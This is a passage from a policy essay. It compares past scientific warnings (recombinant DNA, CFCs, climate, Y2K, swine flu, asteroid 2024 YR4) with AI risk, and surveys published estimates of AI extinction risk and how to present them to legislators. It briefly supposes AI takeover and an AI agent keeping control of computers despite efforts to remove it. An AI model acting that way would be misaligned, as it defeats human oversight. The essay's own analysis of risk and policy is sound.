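About 150 biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. On the last evening, a lawyer described how courts might hold them liable for accidents and suggested that the secretary of labor could end up writing their rules. This made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. By noon the next day, they had agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for those that seemed more hazardous. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had served on the committee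 that called for the pause.

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day, a little over seven months after the letter. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. The NIH preferred guidelines to formal regulations partly because guidelines were easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, but companies that took no federal money did not have to follow them.

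#### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" and "making it in private". The Senate passed his bill for a commission on new biomedical science in May 1976, but it died in the House. Members proposed 14 more bills by the end of 1978, and none became law (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*).

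Local governments moved faster. Harvard and MIT paused their riskier experiments at the request of the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, while a citizens' board studied them. In February 1977, the council allowed the work to resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

Many researchers asked Congress for a uniform national standard to avoid different rules in every town. They then fought the resulting Senate bill, as Fields describes in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The bill would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of them from outside biology. Most people expected a law to adopt the NIH safety guidelines, so the dispute was mainly about who would enforce them and whether towns could add their own rules.

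That second question also delayed the House. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support for a bill after an amendment weakened the clause overriding local laws. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, and congressional staff found errors in it. The House committee restored the strong override, but Kennedy's Senate bill had none. Congress is having much the same dispute about whether a federal AI law should override state laws.

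Spivak and colleagues suggest several reasons why Congress lost interest. Legislators may not have understood the science, the ethical objections never won over a majority, and the benefits were becoming clear. In 1978, scientists used recombinant DNA to make human insulin.

By 1982, many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and the NIH had relaxed its guidelines several times. Some critics therefore think the pause was unnecessary. Fredrickson replies that nobody should judge Asilomar by what scientists learned later. He helped run the policy he is defending, but his argument is reasonable. The pause lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment, a modest restriction when nobody could yet measure the hazard. The decision to leave the public out of the meeting is harder to defend, since town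 councils and Congress spent the next few years arguing about rules they had not helped make.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained in *Nature* why their stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to another oxygen atom, and can repeat this until it has destroyed tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer.

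When Molina and Rowland predicted that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, nobody had yet measured any loss. They took their prediction to the press in September 1974, and Congress held hearings that December. They asked for a simple measure, an end to CFCs in spray cans, which accounted for about half of American CFC use. In March 1978, three years and nine months after their paper, federal agencies banned most such sprays.

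The agencies could act without a new law about ozone. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a general law on toxic chemicals that Congress had passed in 1976. Good substitutes also existed. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job as aerosols, other propellants were often cheaper, and many consumers had switched before the ban.

In 1977 Congress also let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health, without requiring proof of harm. But under President Ronald Reagan the EPA chose not to use this power, and an environmental group sued in 1984 to make it act. Meanwhile companies were using more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning, where substitutes were more expensive or did not exist.

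In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s, a loss that became known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, a little over 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and agreed to halve the use of CFCs by about the end of the century. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

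DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a threat to health. This was an if-then commitment of the kind AI companies now make, and it had a predictable problem, which was that nobody outside DuPont had the authority to decide when the condition had been met. When three senators asked DuPont to honour the commitment in early 1988, the chairman replied that the evidence did not justify doing so. Then, in March, an expert panel led by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

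When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole, and the negotiators worked from predictions of gradual worldwide ozone loss. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disputed the common account that the protocol was a response to the hole. The hole probably still helped, because it made ozone loss frightening to voters who would not have studied atmospheric models.

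The prospect of a law helped to produce substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration and foam. DuPont had studied possible replacements in the 1970s but dropped most of that work around 1980, because the replacements would cost more and no law required anyone to buy them. It resumed the research in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. Legislators who wait for an industry to find a safe alternative before regulating may therefore wait a long time.

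### Climate change

Scientists had understood the basic greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Scientists had not yet settled whether the warming had become large enough to detect.

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, told the Senate energy committee that global warming had begun. He had given senators similar warnings before, most recently in November 1987, and few people noticed. This time the country was in a severe drought, the temperature in Washington was in the high nineties Fahrenheit, and his testimony made front pages.

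Part of that was planning, as Senator Tim Wirth of Colorado, who arranged the hearing, wanted it in summer. In 2007 he told PBS that his staff had looked up which day was usually the hottest and had opened the windows the night before so that the air conditioning would not work. In 2015 he told the *Washington Post* that he had repeated the story about the windows but had since learned that it wasn't true. The windows story has lasted because it appeals both to people who admire clever staging and to people who think the hearing was a trick.

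Hansen's "99 per cent" also changed in the retelling. He found that recent temperatures were about 0.4°C above the 1950 to 1980 average, roughly three times the usual year-to-year variation. He put the probability of such a warming by chance at about 1 per cent, so he was 99 per cent confident that the warming was real. He claimed separately, with "a high degree of confidence", that the greenhouse effect was the cause. The *New York Times* merged the two claims and reported that he was 99 per cent certain that artificial gases had caused the trend.

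Many climate scientists thought at the time that his claim about the cause was premature. The planet kept warming, and later research supported him. But the episode shows how easily people can take a number given for one claim and attach it to another. The same could happen to Kennedy's "one per cent" or Hinton's "maybe a year".

Hansen did not ask senators for a particular law. The following month, Wirth introduced a bill to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2000, but it did not pass. Congress set up a research programme in 1990, and the Senate approved a climate treaty without binding limits in 1992. In 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited American emissions without also requiring developing countries, including China, to limit theirs. The House passed a bill to limit emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

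Congress passed its first major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022, 34 years after Hansen's testimony. It offered roughly $370 billion for clean energy and related programmes but set no general limit on emissions. Democrats passed it without Republican votes by treating it as a budget measure. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its tax credits early.

Hansen could be seen as having failed, because emissions kept rising for decades. He may also have done all a witness can do by making the subject impossible to ignore, since he could not control what followed. Coal, oil and car companies organised against limits on emissions within about a year of his testimony, and cutting fossil fuel use would have affected nearly every household. His experience suggests that a dramatic hearing is a poor way to get legislation passed quickly, and that it helps more to have a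 bill and enough votes ready before the hearing.

### The year-2000 computer fault

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so "65" meant 1965. Many systems would therefore treat the year 2000 as 1900, and might miscalculate pensions, reject valid credit cards or shut down. Programmers had pointed this out for decades. Anyone could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, but nobody knew how many important systems had it.

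Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York wrote to President Bill Clinton on 31 July 1996 about the year 2000 computer fault, enclosing a study by Congress's researchers. He asked Clinton to put one aide in charge and to have every federal agency, and every company doing business with the government, ready by 1 January 1999, which would leave a year for testing. Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen, a former budget official, in February 1998, 18 months after the letter and 23 months before 1 January 2000.

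Congress then moved quickly on the Year 2000 computer problem. The Senate created a special committee in April 1998. In October, Congress provided more than $3 billion in emergency money and passed a law that protected companies from some legal risks when they shared information about the problem. That law took under three months from introduction to signature. A second law in July 1999 limited lawsuits over failures. Federal agencies spent around $8.5 billion on repairs, and the Commerce Department estimated the total cost to the country at about $100 billion.

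Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon lost the use of data from some spy satellites for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so staff wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Little went wrong, but that alone could not show whether the money for Y2K repairs was well spent, because the result would have been the same if the fault had never been serious. Better evidence comes from Italy, Russia and many small businesses, which prepared less and also had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was therefore unnecessary, and that people could have repaired less important systems after they failed.

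Defenders of the programme answer that these places depended less on old computers, or bought software that American companies had already fixed. They also point out that countries that started late could use repair methods others had paid to develop. The Senate's special committee concluded in February 2000 that the effort had averted a crisis. Both sides may be partly right. It made sense to check in advance the systems that run power stations or pay pensions, but a shop could probably have waited to fix its till until a fault appeared.

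AI legislation would face the same difficulty. If Congress passed a strict law and no catastrophe followed, supporters would credit the law and opponents would call it a waste. A law that required developers to record near misses would at least give both sides evidence to examine.

### What helped governments to act

The table compares the warnings on five conditions that people often use to explain why some succeeded. It lists the two decisions on CFCs separately because the conditions had changed by 1987.

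| Warning | Visible evidence | Substitute | Organised opposition | Fixed date | Clear ask | Time to main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Laboratory results only | Does not apply, since the ask was to build | Little, as the work was mostly secret | No, but Germany seemed close | Yes | 2 years 5 months |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None of harm | Safer laboratories and weakened bacteria | Little to the guidelines, strong to the bills | No | Yes | 7 months for interim rules; no federal law |
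| CFCs in sprays, 1974 | None of harm | Cheap and familiar | Moderate | No | Yes | 3 years 9 months |
| CFCs worldwide | Ozone hole, cause unproven | Promising but unfinished | Strong, then weakening | No | Yes | 13 years 3 months |
| Climate, 1988 | A hot summer and a warming trend | Expensive at the time | Very strong | No | Not from Hansen | 34 years |
| Year 2000, 1996 | Easy to demonstrate | Repaired software | Very little | 1 January 2000 | Yes | 18 months |

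The clearest pattern is that governments can act before anyone has visibly been harmed, as they did on recombinant DNA, CFC sprays and the year-2000 fault. They acted slowest on climate, where the opposition was strongest and the substitutes were expensive. In every case except climate, executive officials or agencies took the first substantial step, usually with powers or money they already had.

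The table doesn't support a stronger conclusion than this. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover only a few of them. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case ended, which makes it tempting to call the opposition "weak" wherever governments acted.

Measuring how often scientists' warnings succeed would require a full list of them, including the forgotten failures. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four, including the swine flu alarm of 1976, had led to unnecessary regulation. This suggests that critics call warnings false too readily, but it doesn't show how often governments listen to the true ones.

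### How far the comparison holds for AI

The evidence about AI falls somewhere between that for recombinant DNA in 1974 and that for the year-2000 fault. The Hugging Face breach really happened, but nobody can test for a loss of control as safely as programmers could test for the year-2000 fault by setting a clock forward. Supporters of early action have to argue from small failures to a much larger one, as Molina and Rowland argued from chemistry to a thinner ozone layer. The chemists could roughly calculate the size of the effect, but estimates of the risk from AI still differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

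For some purposes, safer systems can replace more dangerous AI. A hospital that wants help reading scans does not need a system that can carry out its own research, and Tristan Harris's controllable "tool" AI is meant to fill such needs. People who bought spray deodorant did not need it to contain CFCs, but companies want the more dangerous AI ability for its own sake. OpenAI, for example, has set a date for building an automated AI researcher. Still, DuPont resumed its search for safer gases when it expected regulation, and AI developers might likewise invest more in methods of control if they expected a law to require them.

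The politics of AI look less like those of climate change than one might expect, because Dario Amodei wants a slower pace and OpenAI has lobbied for mandatory rules. Biologists took a similar position in the 1970s, but their support disappeared once Congress wrote a bill that gave outsiders power over their work. AI companies may do the same, so their support for "regulation" is weak evidence until they have to take a position on a specific bill. They also have far more money at stake than university biologists did. President Trump opposes regulating AI, whereas Roosevelt, the NIH and eventually Clinton were willing to act.

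Hinton's "maybe a year" is a less definite deadline than 1 January 2000, when computers would have to handle the new century's dates. Nobody could dispute that date, and no legislator could postpone it. If September 2027 passes without a disaster, many people will conclude that Hinton was wrong, even if he was only early. Triggers can partly replace a fixed date, although the DuPont episode suggests that somebody other than the company has to judge whether the condition is met.

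AI probably compares worst with earlier technologies on how clearly lawmakers have been told what to do. Berg's committee named two types of experiment, and Moynihan asked for one person in charge and a date. Members of Congress have heard requests for a permanent AI ban, a temporary pause, a kill switch, licensing, audits and liability, often from people who all say they fear the same thing. Some of these could fit in one bill, but a member who wants to respond to Hinton's warning cannot tell which of them Hinton would consider enough.

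The most serious difference between AI and some of these earlier cases is rivalry between countries. Biologists abroad joined the 1974 pause without their governments fearing military defeat, and the main CFC producers were mostly in countries on friendly terms with one another. Fission is a closer precedent for AI, and a discouraging one. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States and China could easily reach the same deadlock over whether inspections or limits on AI training should come first.

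Governments in the other cases could also correct their mistakes. They strengthened the Montreal Protocol three years after signing it, and the NIH loosened its rules as scientists learned more. Congress couldn't correct its mistakes after an irreversible AI takeover, but it could copy the NIH by giving an agency the authority to start with strict rules and relax them as evidence of safety comes in. The NIH didn't need Congress to act because it already funded most of the research. No federal agency has similar leverage over the companies that train frontier models.

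## Telling lawmakers about a small or disputed chance of catastrophe

People who warn of an AI catastrophe cannot demonstrate it in advance the way programmers could demonstrate the year-2000 bug, so they often give legislators a probability. Published estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, partly because they are answers to different questions.

### The numbers on offer

Some of the lowest well-known estimates come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In teams, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about things like elections and wars, argued about their forecasts and revised them. They finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer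 than 5,000 people being left, at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 per cent and 2.13 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a different panel in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert sees a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The median estimate is 10 per cent if AI by then matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

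AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its best-known question asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer in 2023 as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean had risen to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only 10 per cent of the people invited replied. Researchers at frontier AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

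In September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He named no date, and the phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction. Two years earlier he had told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". He may have become more worried, or he may have been answering a slightly different question.

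In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that this did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

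A much-reported study from MIT set a far lower threshold for catastrophe, counting either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a bad cyberattack might cause. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on that scale by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
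|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% or 10% (medians), depending on AI progress by 2030 |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
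| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |

### Whether the chance is small at all

A legislator might reasonably call 0.38 per cent a small risk, but not 25 per cent. Estimates vary widely even among people who answered the same question. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converted the 2022 tournament's answers on AI extinction into yearly risks. Over the whole period, the middle 90 per cent of non-zero answers ran from roughly one in a million to 37 per cent.

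Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. People who came to a Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave a mean estimate of about 50 per cent before it started. In the tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Some doubters, on the other hand, are unfamiliar with the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas.

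Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about extinction from any cause, the median estimate was 5 per cent with one form of the question and about 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. An aide won't get a neutral figure from a chatbot either, because language models learn from text that includes human estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 such models the AI Impacts question.

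Track records have not settled the dispute either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. This is a reason to distrust very low estimates of extinction risk that assume slow AI progress, though forecasters who were wrong about the Olympiad may still be right about extinction.

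In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants debate the existential risk from AI. Afterwards, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's was still 20 per cent. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome in that time, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI becomes dangerous.

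Forecasts can also depend on what forecasters expect governments to do. Some members of the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was unlikely because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. A senator who cites their low estimates as a reason not to legislate has misunderstood them, since the estimates are low partly because these forecasters expected lawmakers to act.

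### What an expected-loss calculation can settle

The case for acting now rests on comparing a law's cost with its expected benefit, which is the probability of catastrophe times the share of that risk the law removes times the loss a catastrophe would cause. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so the loss of all 340 million American lives would come to roughly $4,400 trillion, even without counting deaths elsewhere. By this measure, a law that costs $100 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk is worth passing if the probability of catastrophe is above about 1 in 440.

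| Chance of extinction | Expected American deaths | Value of removing 1% of the risk | Share of the risk the law must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.4 million | $177 billion | 0.6% |
| 3% | 10 million | $1.3 trillion | 0.08% |
| 25% | 85 million | $11 trillion | 0.009% |

The law is worth its cost in every row, even though the highest probability is more than sixty times the lowest. (The last row treats Amodei's 25 per cent as the probability of extinction, though he didn't say he meant that.) A legislator who accepts the method could stop arguing about p and ask whether the law would really remove a hundredth of the risk, which nobody has measured. A supporter of racing to superintelligence could claim the same reduction for a $100 billion subsidy to the most careful American company, and the calculation would support the subsidy just as strongly. If the law made catastrophe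 slightly more likely, by handing the lead to a more reckless rival, the $177 billion would be a loss.

The estimate of L is no more certain. The $13 million comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and multiplying it by the whole population gives about 150 times what the country produces in a year. Some philosophers would also count everyone who might live in the future, which makes L so large that almost any p is enough.

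When conflicting estimates are averaged, a high one can also dominate the result even if it is thought unlikely to be right. A senator who is 90 per cent sure that the 0.4 per cent estimate is right, and gives the other 10 per cent to Amodei's 25 per cent, should use 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 25, or about 2.9 per cent. Amodei's figure contributes 2.5 percentage points of that total.

Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However unlikely the man thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Critics suspect that warnings of extinction work the same way, and that a government that listened to them could be manipulated by anyone with a frightening enough story.

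One reply is that even a 0.4 per cent chance is too large to count as Pascal's mugging, an argument for acting on a minute chance of an enormous loss. Spread over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, it is about 1 in 19,500 a year. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious core damage at a reactor below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and a damaged core would be a far smaller disaster. Freitas-Groff (2023) compared AI with various classes of past events and estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He concluded that AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, though most of his comparisons did not put the chance of doom above 50 per cent.

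Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next day, which is a risk such men ignore. But whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on the length of time over which it is measured. The AI risk is 1 in 250 over the period to 2100, well above Buffon's cut-off, but 1 in 19,500 a year, which is below it. A Congress that applied the rule annually would therefore ignore the danger every year until 2100.

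It seems better to ask what evidence supports the number. The man could learn little about the mugger's promise before the next day, whereas tests and incidents can raise or lower an honest estimate of AI risk. The estimate may still be inaccurate, but a legislator can check the evidence for it.

### How people hear such numbers

People often react to how bad an outcome is and give little thought to how likely it is. The law professor Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that name. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, they offered an average of $71 to remove a risk of 1 in a million and $194 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000. When he described it as gruesome and painful, the averages were $133 and $241, so a tenfold increase in risk less than doubled the payment.

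Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found a stronger version of this effect in 2001. Their participants would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. Extinction is also upsetting, so lawmakers who hear it described vividly may react to a 0.4 per cent chance much as they would to a 25 per cent chance.

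Large losses can also leave people unmoved. In a 1997 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, as if each life were worth much less when more were at risk. In a later experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a named, hungry seven-year-old girl from Mali and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people short of food. Adding the statistics to the girl's story cut the average gift to $1.43.

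In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet most people who had used chatbots found them helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Numbing could explain this contrast, or people may answer such polls without thinking hard about them.

Describing probabilities in words causes a different problem, because readers may not take the words as intended. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very likely" as a chance above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as one below 10 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each one conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC's definitions, even among volunteers who had a table of those definitions in front of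 them. Answers were more accurate when each sentence gave the numerical range beside the words. In 2014 the team found the same in 24 countries and 17 languages.

Intelligence officials do no better at agreeing on what words for probability mean. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One senator may take "meaningful risk" to mean 2 per cent and another 40 per cent.

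Most of these experiments used students or the general public. Jona Linde and Barbara Vis tested sitting members of the Dutch parliament with standard real-money gambles and made-up political decisions. The politicians departed from expected-value reasoning in the same directions as other people, though somewhat less. In the political scenarios, they seemed to judge gains and losses more by votes than by policy. Lior Sheffer and colleagues tested politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone as other people to several common errors, including sticking with the status quo and with projects they had already spent money on. The way a choice was framed also strongly affected the risks they would take.

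None of this research tested warnings of extinction on legislators, but it gives little reason to expect members of Congress to correct a badly presented probability on their own.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories found a swine flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Thirteen soldiers had fallen ill, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected several hundred others without making them seriously ill. Nobody found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix.

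David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, consulted his outside advisers on 10 March. He then warned in a memo of a "strong possibility" of a swine flu epidemic that winter and recommended vaccinating the whole country at a cost of about $135 million. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, later investigated for the government and published *The Swine Flu Affair* in 1978. They asked the experts what odds they had privately given an epidemic, which nobody had done at the time, and the answers ran from about 2 to 20 per cent.

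The warning lost its uncertainty as it reached more senior officials. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director: "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976." That figure was roughly the 1918 death rate applied to a larger population, and Mathews gave no probability for it. He later explained that once he heard the chance was not zero, he thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that it had seemed too unlikely to act on.

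President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him, and Congress funded it within three weeks. But the manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the vaccine, so Congress had to pass a second law in August making the government liable for injuries. Vaccinations began on 1 October. Less than two weeks later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and several states briefly stopped vaccinating, although investigators found no sign that the vaccine was to blame.

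By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors then noticed extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The rate was later estimated at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. The pandemic never came, and the new administration removed Sencer two months later.

The virus's disappearance does not make the whole decision foolish. A 2 per cent chance of a million deaths is 20,000 expected deaths, compared with about 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré. The stronger criticism is that one decision in March covered both making the vaccine and injecting it. Russell Alexander, one of Sencer's advisers, had asked what evidence should move the country from stockpiling to vaccinating, and nobody gave him a proper answer. Sencer's side had an argument for not waiting, since flu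 spreads quickly and a vaccine takes about two weeks to work, so a stockpile might have been used too late. But if officials had written down what evidence they needed before vaccinating, a quiet summer would have given them a reason to reconsider. Instead, they had no agreed point at which to do so.

### An asteroid's changing odds

Congress has handled the risk of an asteroid strike with much less drama, even after fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994 and left scars the size of the Earth. In 1998, at Congress's direction, NASA set out to find within ten years 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. It met that target about two years late. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it had no budget for a new survey, and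 by the deadline it had found fewer than half.

These laws mostly supported gathering information, which suits a risk that people cannot yet measure well. They also left astronomers with an agreed routine, in which a warning network tells governments about any asteroid over ten metres wide once its chance of hitting the Earth passes 1 per cent.

Astronomers used this routine for 2024 YR4, an asteroid big enough to destroy a city, after discovering it on 27 December 2024. A month later NASA put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at just over 1 per cent. The estimate reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest ever for an asteroid of that size, then fell to 0.28 per cent two days later and to 0.004 per cent by 24 February.

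The chance rose because better observations narrowed the range of positions the asteroid could be in during 2032, not because anyone had made a mistake. If the range is 100 Earths wide and includes the Earth, the chance of a hit is about 1 per cent. If better observations narrow it to 32 Earths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. Further observations usually narrow the range until the Earth is outside it. Astronomers could say in advance that the chance might rise before it fell, and which observations would settle the matter.

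AI forecasters cannot do this nearly as well, because they have no equation like the one for an orbit. If a senator hears an estimate of 3 per cent this year and 10 per cent next year, the danger may have grown, or the briefer may have used a different survey.

### What a sound statement contains

A legislator needs to hear what outcome the number refers to and by when, since Amodei's 25 per cent is hard to use without either. The swine flu case shows why the range should come too. Mathews might have written a different note if someone had told him "2 to 20 per cent". The briefer should also explain why informed people disagree, and answer Alexander's question by naming the evidence that would change the estimate. For AI, such a statement might run:

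In a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave a median estimate of about 0.4 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 per cent. In 2024, AI researchers gave a median of 10 per cent on a broader question that included permanent loss of human control and set no deadline. Forecasters disagree mainly about how soon AI will become dangerous and whether governments would react to smaller disasters beforehand. Estimates of the risk should rise if an AI agent keeps control of computers for weeks despite competent efforts to remove it, and fall if AI stops getting better at AI research for a year.

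The evidence on trust is fairly reassuring for a briefer who wants to give lawmakers a range of probabilities. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, and found that giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly. Saying vaguely that a figure was uncertain lowered it more. Someone will still object that a range sounds evasive and lets each listener pick the end they like. A briefer can also give a personal estimate within the range, as long as the legislator can tell it apart from the surveys.

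### When a deadline passes quietly

Some people warn that the danger is close. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano warning of a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warning of an intelligence explosion in 2027. The magazine adds that the six-month view is unusual even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are a few years away.

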